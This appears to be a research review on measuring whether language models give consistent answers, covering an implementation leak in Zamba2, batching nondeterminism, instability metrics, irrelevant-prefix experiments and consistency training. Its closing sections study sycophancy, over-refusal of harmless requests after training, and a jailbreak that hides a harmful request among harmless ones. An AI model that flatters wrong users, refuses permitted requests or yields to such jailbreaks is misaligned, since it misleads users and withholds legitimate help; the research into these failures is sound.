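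The finding applies only to the reference version of the code, written in the programming framework PyTorch. Servers often use faster, hardware-specific programs called kernels, which the team could not install and did not test. But the reference version runs on any machine without them, including all ordinary processors, and researchers use it often. The model card *Zamba2 1.2B* advises against running without the kernels because the model is then slower and uses more memory. A user who accepted those drawbacks would have no reason to expect different results.

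Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 defect to the developers of transformers and proposed a fix. Releasebot's lists of changes for versions 5.15.0 to 5.17.0, released in August and September 2026, do not include the fix. The developers may still have removed the defect in other work, since version 5.15.0 restructured the code of all models with Mamba-type layers and the release after 5.17.0 rewrote a chunk calculation of the kind that contained the error. Rerunning the test on the current version would show whether the defect remains. This matters more now because version 5.15.0 made the fast kernels optional for these models, so users who don't request them get the reference version.

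### A certificate for new models

Because the test takes so little compute, Kim and colleagues propose that developers publish a causal-correctness certificate with every new architecture. The certificate would list the largest difference found in each layer, the threshold, the numerical precision, the test length relative to the model's chunk and window sizes, and the result of the positive control. They want developers to run the test themselves, since outsiders often can't load a model that needs special kernels.

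The audit cannot show how common such defects are, because the team chose its models for variety and not at random, and both failures come from the same three lines of code, so they are effectively one error. Some of the clean results are provisional because the team couldn't plant faults in those models. The team also did not test unusual batch sizes, models in training mode or models split across several machines, and a test on random tokens would miss a leak that only rare inputs trigger. A certificate is worthwhile even if the failure rate is unknown, since the test takes seconds and a missed leak can distort months of development.

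The certificate should also specify which version of the code the developer tested and whether the cache was on, since some faults occur only with the cache on. In transformers, *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* records the repair of one such fault in Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba. With a filled cache, some layers used the stored state when the model processed one new token, but started again from zero when it processed several at once. A result could therefore depend on whether later tokens were part of the same call. This affects speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. The two-pass test would have missed the fault because it runs with the cache off.

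### Models that use later text by design

A leak is an error only in a model that is supposed to work from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, several at a time and in any order. They predict blanks from the visible tokens on both sides. The model can't see the answers during training because the tokens it has to predict are blanked out. The two-pass test would correctly report a leak in such a model, but the leak would not need fixing.

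The design adds computing time. In the standard version, each newly filled blank can change the internal states at every other position, including those of the prompt. Ordinary prefix caching then fails because the stored results go out of date even though the prompt has not changed. *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the work per step for a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens. Attention in both directions takes work proportional to (P + G)². If the prompt's states cannot depend on the answer, the model computes them once, and each step takes work proportional to only G(P + G). With a 10,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, that is about a hundred times less work per step.

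Developers can either accept some error or restrict the design, as *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains. Bi-Cache, which allows some error, reuses the states of a shared prefix only in the early layers, where they stay stable. *Affix Cache for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) also reuses old states but selects them by token instead of by layer.

A block diffusion model works in both directions inside a block but only from left to right between blocks. With one-token blocks it is an ordinary language model, and with a single block for the whole text it is a full diffusion model. Finished blocks do not change, so their cached states remain exact. Strict prefix invariance therefore holds between blocks, but not between tokens within a block.

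A careless implementation can still break prefix invariance. *Training Hybrid Block Diffusion Language Models with Partial Bidirectionality* (2026) requires cached states to depend only on the finished prefix. A Mamba layer that also runs backwards over the whole text violates this condition, because its states for the prefix depend on the unfinished block. The paper avoids this by running the backward pass only inside the current block.

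### Numerical differences between runs

Even a correct model can give different results for the same text on different occasions. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. (This temperature is separate from the one in the attention formula.) Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post that *Notes & Learnings* (2025) summarises.

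Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. At standard double precision, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and common kernels add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Server load can therefore change the last digits of a user's result. This seldom matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

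In the lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's article on the work. All the outputs were identical when the kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size. Morph says full determinism adds about 34% to computing time.

Rounding can also cause false alarms in an audit. Kim and colleagues got differences of exactly zero because their two inputs had the same length and went through the same code. But their check comparing a correct model's results with and without its cache raised a false alarm over a difference of 0.000185, probably from rounding. Testers who use a public service cannot choose the batch, so if they send a question once alone and once after an irrelevant paragraph, the answers may differ even if the paragraph had no effect.

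## How consistency is measured

A model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so measures of consistency either compare success rates over many runs or count changed answers and allow for those that would have changed anyway.

### Why one run per question is not enough

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability s. A single run, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, gives an unbiased estimate of s with variance s(1 − s). *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that this estimate is noisiest when s is near 0.5. Testers can instead ask the question n times and use the fraction of right answers, which has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). At s = 0.5, that is 11 percentage points for 20 runs and 5 points for 100.

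Repeated runs are needed even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests agents that build websites, with and without a simulated user who gives feedback only after the first attempt fails. First attempts should therefore have the same result in both conditions. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still passed in one condition and failed in the other on the first attempt.

The variation also differs between models. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, repeated every condition three times. The standard deviation of a score ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The standard deviation pooled over all models and conditions implied that two single runs had to differ by at least 1.93 points for the difference to be meaningful.

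*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise. Comparing two conditions on the same questions can greatly reduce data noise, because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other.

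### Net change, flip rate, INS and WTD

Zhang and colleagues define their measures for N questions and M irrelevant prefixes. Let sᵢ₀ be the success probability on question i alone, and sᵢⱼ the success probability after prefix j. The change on question i is

Δᵢ = (1/M) · Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The net change in accuracy, the instability (INS) and the worst-tail degradation (WTD) are then

net change = (1/N) · Σᵢ Δᵢ

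INS = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

WTD = −(1/m) · (sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ)

INS counts gains and losses alike. WTD is the average loss over the m questions that the context harms most, where m is set to a chosen share of all questions (10% in the experiments).

The flip rate needs only one run per condition. If aᵢ₀ and aᵢ₁ record whether the answer to question i was right without and with the prefix, then

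flip rate = (number of questions with aᵢ₀ ≠ aᵢ₁) / N

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied this measure to models compressed to save memory. Accuracy stayed about the same after compression, but some right answers became wrong and a similar number of wrong ones became right. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts a flip whenever the model's preferred option changes, even from one wrong option to another, which is closer to the definition of behavioural invariance.

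Five questions are enough to show how the measures differ. The last two columns give the chance that the model is right in exactly one of two runs. If the runs have success probabilities s and s′, this chance is s(1 − s′) + s′(1 − s).

| Question | Success alone | Success with prefix | Change | Flip chance, alone against prefix | Flip chance, alone against alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
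| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 66% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 44% | 30% |

Accuracy is 64% in both conditions, so the net change is 0. The absolute changes add up to 1.2, so INS is 24 points. If the tail is the worst fifth, it contains only question 2, and WTD is 60 points.

The expected flip rate is 44%, but two runs without any prefix would disagree on about 30% of the questions. Question 5 flips nearly half the time although the prefix has no effect on it. On question 3, the prefix raises the success probability by 20 points without changing the chance of a flip, because the model succeeds half the time without the prefix, and such a result is equally likely to match or differ from any other. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the disagreement rate between reruns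 under unchanged conditions. *Sirius-Tiamat* provides this rate by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and orderings.

INS can also miss changes, because it averages over the prefixes before taking the absolute value. If one prefix raises the success probability on a question from 0.5 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1, Δᵢ is zero. Taking the absolute value separately for each prefix would solve this but require many more runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times alone and twice after each of ten prefixes, and two runs are far too few to estimate the effect of one prefix.

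### The noise floor

Estimates of INS and WTD are usually above zero even when the context has no effect. Random errors of opposite sign tend to cancel in the net change, but they accumulate in INS because it takes absolute values. WTD selects the questions with the largest apparent losses, and some of those questions scored low in the runs with a prefix only by chance.

With 20 runs in each condition, the two estimated success rates for question 5 would differ by about 12 points on average, even though the true rates are equal. In a test of 500 such questions, chance alone would produce an INS of about 12 points and an average loss of about 27 points among the worst tenth.

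Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments by redrawing from existing results. For each question, they draw at random from the 20 results without context, putting each one back before the next draw. One group of draws represents the baseline and ten others represent the prefixes. All the groups come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance. The researchers calculate INS and WTD for this simulated experiment, repeat it 1,000 times, and subtract the averages from the observed values. If the success rates in the table above were estimates from 20 runs each, the floor for INS would be about 8.5 points, leaving about 15.5 of the 24.

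The correction can remove most of a score or only a small part of it. On GPQA, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a raw INS of 6.6 points and a floor of 5.3, while Mistral-Large-3 had a raw WTD of 65.3 points and a floor of 12.1.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the noise floor is only approximate. Noise inflates an absolute change most when the true change is near zero, and hardly at all when the true change is so large that chance seldom reverses its sign, so subtracting the full floor removes too much from large changes. To check WTD, they also chose the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the losses on the other half, where the chance losses that got a question selected don't recur. This method gave a higher WTD than subtraction in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, including Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where it gave 61.7 points instead of 53.2. The WTD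 figures corrected by subtraction are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Outcome consistency

A model can also be inconsistent when its input doesn't change at all. For this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency over T tasks, where pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t:

outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

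A task's consistency score is the chance that two runs agree minus the chance that they disagree. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the score is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. A task scores 1 whether every run succeeds or every run fails, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Outcome consistency doesn't measure sensitivity to context. If a model always answers a question correctly on its own and never answers it correctly after a prefix, it scores a perfect 1 in both conditions. The measure can still show a change that accuracy doesn't. In the five-question example, adding the prefix lowers it from 0.41 to 0.28 because several success rates move closer to 0.5.

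Estimates from few runs are too high on average. With K runs per task, the expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/K, so a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0. A task run only once always scores 1.

### What a McNemar test can detect

Some researchers test whether answers differ significantly between versions of a question instead of measuring how much they differ. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 108 short logic questions about geometric figures. They also asked three other versions of the questions, which added facts such as the number of sides of a triangle, replaced the figures' names with invented words, or negated the final question. They compared the answers between versions with a McNemar test. Every p-value was above 0.1, and they concluded that the models' behaviour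 was mainly invariant.

The test uses only the questions whose result changed. If b of them went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If ten results flip from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the statistic is zero, the value that indicates no difference, even though 20 of the 108 results have changed. If 15 flip one way and five the other, the statistic is 5 and the p-value is about 0.025. Both cases have 20 flips, so the test detects only an imbalance between the two directions, which in effect means it tests whether accuracy changed.

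Raganato and colleagues rightly argue that accuracy alone can't establish invariability, since two sets of answers could each be 50% correct without agreeing on any question. But if their test compares right and wrong answers, it also gives a statistic of zero in that case. They had also set aside the pairs of versions whose accuracy differed significantly, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference in the remaining pairs. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the rewording did not consistently help or hurt most models. Because they ran every model three times, they could have compared how often answers differ between versions with how often they differ between runs of one version.

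A McNemar test is appropriate when the direction of change matters. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to compare the tasks an agent starts solving consistently after its setup changes with those it stops solving consistently. The paper also applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task, which can detect smaller shifts.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

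Many studies have found that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout greatly change benchmark scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark that differed in instruction wording, answer format or option labels. The models always generated the most probable next token.

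Researchers compared two kinds of grading. The older kind follows fixed rules and, for multiple-choice questions, often compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options without letting it write a reply. If the model would have begun its reply some other way, it may give every option a tiny probability, and the score then depends on small differences between these probabilities. The other kind uses a second language model as a judge. The judge is given the question, the correct answer and the written reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

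On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older method. Using a judge cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5. It also made the rankings of the four open models much more stable, raising their average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means the order is identical). For mathematics, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as a judge, so a judge isn't always necessary.

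This is strong evidence that poor grading can create apparent sensitivity, but weaker evidence that the models' answers are stable, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a standard deviation of accuracy, just as they do in net change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, while the other 14% changed at least once even though the model's overall accuracy barely moved. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had identical results, and on GPQA 52% did. Hua and colleagues present these figures as support for their conclusion, but the figures indicate considerable instability at the level of individual questions. A comparison of only two templates would find fewer changes, and some of the changes may be variation between runs.

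Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a wider range of changes, including typos, split words, extra spaces, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Average performance fell by up to about 21%. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They also split the variance of the results, each coded 1 or 0, into two parts:

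Var(result) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) reflects differences in difficulty between questions. V(prompt) is the average variance within a question across its altered versions. It made up roughly half of the total variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Doubling V(prompt) gives the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question produce different results. For example, a model with 60% accuracy has a total variance of 0.24. If half of that, 0.12, is V(prompt), the chance is 24%.

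Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so V(prompt) includes variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound. It can greatly overstate the effect of the alterations, because a model that ignored them all but had a 50% chance of success on every question would have a V(prompt) share of 100%.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered scores by an average of at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models and 5.7 points for GPT-5. Typos and other changes to words lowered scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points for all eight. Hua and colleagues found that average scores were stable, but they tested reworded templates and never misspelled the questions, so the two sets of results are compatible. The typo test is also severe, because its default setting gives each word a 50% chance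 of an error. Romanou and colleagues checked that the altered questions kept the information needed to answer them, but the questions could still be harder to read.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) takes prompt sensitivity as given and presents a method for choosing how many versions of a prompt to test. It treats a model's score as a random quantity that depends on which version the tester uses, and estimates the score's mean and variance. The tester first runs an inexpensive model on 100 versions, then finds the smallest number of versions whose estimates fall within 0.01 of the estimates from all 100 at least 90% of the time. The tester then uses that number for every model.

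One study applied the method to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could choose a prompt that supported a particular ranking. The number of prompt versions needed varied by model and benchmark.

The spread in *ReliableEval* has several causes besides wording. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1.0, and no prompt was repeated to measure the noise this added. On SimpleQA, each version used a different random sample of 1,000 questions out of about 4,000. For a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly, that sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, more than the recipe's margin of 0.01 (1 point). A judge graded the SimpleQA answers, so rigid answer matching does not explain the spread there, but the design does not separate the prompt's effect from the other causes.

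### What repeated runs and better grading can settle

Repeated runs help show whether changes in results are due to chance. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided their runs into two halves and calculated each question's change separately in each half. If the context had no effect, the two sets of changes would be unrelated. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between them averaged 0.73 and was at least 0.60 for every model, so much of the measured instability is reproducible. None of the three studies of prompt wording provides a comparable check.

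Using a better grader answers the objection that the model was right and the grader missed it. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade written replies, so the fault that Hua and colleagues found in probability-based scoring doesn't affect their main results. But a judge model can add its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues in response to Hua and colleagues that even if a judge absorbs a benchmark's sensitivity, researchers still need to measure the judge's sensitivity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent instructions to a judge produced different majority verdicts on several of only ten questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the format of the judge's prompt moved scores by more than 5 points for one pair of models, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6 points. The effect of format was different for a second pair.

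These results are less worrying for questions with a known answer, where the judge only has to compare two answers. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points.

Neither remedy can show that a prompt change should have made no difference. Tests that put unrelated text before an unchanged question largely avoid this problem, but they take a lot of compute to run properly. Zhang and colleagues' design requires a model to process about 100 million tokens of meaningless text per benchmark if it uses 500 questions, ten prefixes of 10,000 tokens and two runs per prefix.

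## Experiments that put irrelevant text before a question

In an early experiment on irrelevant text, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic word problems. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. Their paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, reports that of the problems OpenAI's models of the time could solve in their original form, at most 18% were still solved with every type of added sentence. This standard is severe because one failure counts against a problem. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each of 40 variants would solve all 40 only 45% of the time. The models could usually do the arithmetic, since at least one of 20 sampled solutions was right in up to 99.7% of cases. Telling them to ignore irrelevant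 information also helped.

Later experiments have used stronger models, harder questions and longer distracting text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control exactly which irrelevant statements they added. These statements affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic within each step.

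*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets, adding either a random document or an unrelated chat history to the prompt. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the document and to 62.5 with the chat history. The paper reports that random documents lowered the average score of a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 64%. The drop is this large because the paper uses the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, and the model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores fell by 25%.

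### Pseudo-words before benchmark questions

These studies mainly report falls in average scores. Zhang and colleagues asked whether individual answers stay the same when the average does. Their standard prefix consists of pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters, excluding anything that resembles common English. They made ten prefixes of 10,000 tokens each and sent each one as a separate user message before the question.

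The 1,690 questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without a prefix and twice after each prefix, giving about 540,000 answers. The researchers turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if it could not be turned off, and used a ninth model to grade the answers.

Average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy on individual questions changed more. The table shows the MMLU-Pro results, including INS (the average absolute change per question) and WTD (the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions), both with the noise floor subtracted.

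| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Net change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

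The accuracy of gpt-4.1 did not change, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Averaged over all 500 questions, the gains and the losses were each about two points, but the average loss on the worst-affected tenth was 19.7 points. Among the models that ran without reasoning, gpt-5.5 was the steadiest overall, with an INS of at most 4.9 points and a WTD of at most 12.2 on any benchmark. Mistral-Large-3 had the largest losses, with a WTD of 53.2 points on GPQA, the highest in the study, and 51.6 on SimpleQA. A loss of 53 points would, for example, lower the chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 37%. The worst tenth of GPQA contains only 19 questions, so the GPQA figure is uncertain, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from the split-sample check is 40 points.

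In most models, most of the instability did not show up in average accuracy, but there were exceptions. The highest INS was 13.6 points, for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, where most of the change was improvement and average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Average accuracy fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA, and by 3.0 points on GPQA and 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro for Mistral-Large-3.

The instability was also concentrated in a minority of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. The pseudo-words made little or no difference on most questions.

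### What goes wrong in an affected answer

Some of the affected questions are easy, such as 22 / 2 + 9. Without the prefix, gpt-5.4 first answered 19, then worked through the sum, reached 20 and corrected itself. With the prefix, it again began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The prefix helped on another question, about which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. When gpt-5.4 saw the question alone, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel. After the pseudo-words, it gave the right answer, E.

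Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5.5 classify the errors on questions where gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that appeared with the prefix and 37% of those that disappeared. Another 21% of the errors that disappeared came from answering a different question from the one asked. On SimpleQA, nearly all changes involved false facts. For instance, with the prefix, gpt-5.4 named Napoli instead of Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group.

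Contextual entrainment, the bias towards words already in the context, cannot fully explain these changes, because the pseudo-words barely overlap with the questions or answers.

### Which questions change

The questions one model gets wrong after a prefix do little to predict which ones another model will get wrong. For a typical pair of models, the 50 MMLU-Pro questions on which each model's performance dropped most had about eight in common, compared with about five expected by chance. The correlation between models' per-question changes was near zero, and sampling noise does not explain this, because a true correlation of 0.30 would still have produced a measured correlation of at least 0.22.

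A developer therefore cannot reuse one list of fragile questions for every model. Even for a single model, the list may no longer apply after further training. In a test on small open models, the changes caused by irrelevant text in the base version of Google's gemma-4-12B and in its fine-tuned version had a correlation of 0.01.

Uncertainty is a better predictor of the size of the change, though a weak one. Zhang and colleagues measured gpt-5.4's uncertainty about a question by how much its results varied across runs without a prefix. The relationship looked strong at first, partly because both estimates used the same runs. With separate runs, the rank correlation was 0.21. Noise in the estimates would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.21. Rerunning a question can therefore help identify answers that context might change,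 but uncertainty had almost no relationship with whether they got better or worse.

### Length and type of prefix

A prefix of only ten pseudo-word tokens produced measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. Longer prefixes generally produced more in the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested at several lengths, though WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens for gpt-5.4 and levelled off after 100 for gpt-5.5.

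Longer prefixes also affected different questions. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by a 10-token prefix had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by a 100-token prefix, but only 0.08 with those caused by a 10,000-token prefix. For gpt-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. A test with a short prefix can therefore show that a model is unstable, but not which questions it will fail after a long one.

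Three other kinds of prefix also caused instability in gpt-5.4: random tokens from a model's vocabulary, random educational webpages, and 20 earlier turns in which the model answered other questions from the same benchmark. The question-and-answer turns produced the highest INS on both benchmarks tested, perhaps because they most resemble the task. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so they are not always the worst case.

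Changes under different kinds of prefix had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so some questions are sensitive to several kinds of irrelevant text. However, the earlier turns are less clearly irrelevant than the pseudo-words, because they show the model what sort of answer the user has been getting.

A comparison with Lee and colleagues also suggests that conversation is more disruptive than other text. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. The model's score fell by 2.1 points after pseudo-words, 2.9 with a random document, and 12.3 with an unrelated chat history. Only the document and chat results are directly comparable, because they come from the same study. The pseudo-word result comes from the other study, which used different reasoning settings and scoring rules.

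### Reasoning before the answer

Models became much steadier when they reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, to think step by step before answering:

| Benchmark | INS, brief answer | INS, step by step | WTD, brief answer | WTD, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
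| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

Reasoning before answering took about 500 tokens per answer on MMLU-Pro instead of 300. The standard prompt had asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", which allows a model to commit to an answer before working it out. The sum that began with "19" shows how that can go wrong. Reasoning helped less on SimpleQA, probably because it doesn't supply a fact the model has failed to recall.

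Built-in reasoning had a similar effect. Raising gpt-5.4's effort from none to low, which added about 130 reasoning tokens per question, sharply reduced both INS and WTD and brought the model close to gpt-5.5. However, going from medium to high did not lower WTD for either model. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

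Lee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more reasoning makes models perform worse when distracting text is present. They grouped questions by how closely the added text resembled them. Models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the resemblance was greater. But in this comparison they did not vary the amount of reasoning on the same question. Text that resembles the question is harder to dismiss, which could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. The experiment with gpt-5.4 changed the effort setting, so it is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, at least for meaningless prefixes.

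### Instability during training

Zhang and colleagues examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of its training, to find out when instability arises. INS and WTD emerged gradually during pretraining, as the model got better at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, barely changed the model's accuracy but made it much more unstable. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, then increased both accuracy and instability.

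Two other models showed the same pattern. INS rose from 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 6.3 in the fine-tuned version, and WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3. For gemma-4-12B, INS rose from 6.7 to 8.4 and WTD from 24.5 to 40.7, while accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%.

These figures are less reliable than the main results because they were measured differently. The researchers used 1,000-token prefixes and measured the probability of the correct option letter after a fixed opening, instead of letting the model write an answer. Hua and colleagues criticised similar scoring for exaggerating sensitivity. Fine-tuning changes how a model tends to phrase its replies, so some of the increase might reflect a poor fit with the fixed opening. Repeating the comparison with written answers would show whether it does.

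### Limits of the pseudo-word experiment

Pseudo-words make a clean test because they can't contain evidence about any question, but few people would send a model 10,000 tokens of gibberish. A model might reasonably treat such input as a sign that something has gone wrong. Instability also appeared in the tests with webpages and earlier questions, but those tests covered only gpt-5.4 and a small open model.

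The questions also don't require any information from earlier text, so the experiment can't show whether a steady model is filtering its context well or merely making little use of it. The researchers didn't measure whether changes at single steps accumulate over a long task, which they leave to future work.

Most of the results are for models answering without reasoning, but developers often run agents with reasoning on. The eight models include none from Anthropic and only a small one from Google. No one appears to have published a repetition on models released since July 2026. One would be useful because WTD can differ widely between successive models. On MMLU-Pro, it was 26.2 points for gpt-5.4 and 10.0 for its successor, gpt-5.5.

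### Consistency training

A developer who wants invariance can also train for it. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an added cue as it would without the cue. It needs no answer key, because the model supplies its own target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

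1. Give the model a clean prompt and record its answer, y.
2. Add a cue that should not matter, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", to make a wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, by minimising −log p(y | wrapped prompt).

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on internal states instead of answers. It minimises

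average over layers and positions of ‖ h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) ‖²,

where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model. Matching every position made training unstable, so the researchers matched only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

Before training anything, they tested whether matching states could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and replaced its states with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Kukreja and colleagues found a similar result with irrelevant prefixes. Replacing the state at the last position with the one from the bare question recovered an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. Both methods are experimental probes rather than practical defences, because they require a second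 run on the clean prompt.

Both training methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, about equally well in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores on general knowledge did not fall. BCT worked much better against jailbreaks, in which special wording gets a model to carry out a harmful request. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut their success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

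These experiments do not test long irrelevant prefixes. Most of the cues are short and push the model towards a particular bad response, which pseudo-words do not do. The closest case is a jailbreak that hides a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones, but the researchers measured refusals rather than correct answers. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

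### Later work on consistency training

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added attention weights and the internal activations of feed-forward layers as training targets, and applied the method to four new problems. In one, up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person precede a question and lead the model to adopt that person's identity and views. Both BCT and the feed-forward version, when trained only on facts about Hitler, stopped the model from adopting any of 44 identities.

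In another test, the user keeps rejecting the model's answers for 20 turns, until its replies resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated such replies, but all three methods that match internal states made them more common. These two tests use more preceding text than the earlier cues, but that text still pulls the model towards a specific behaviour.

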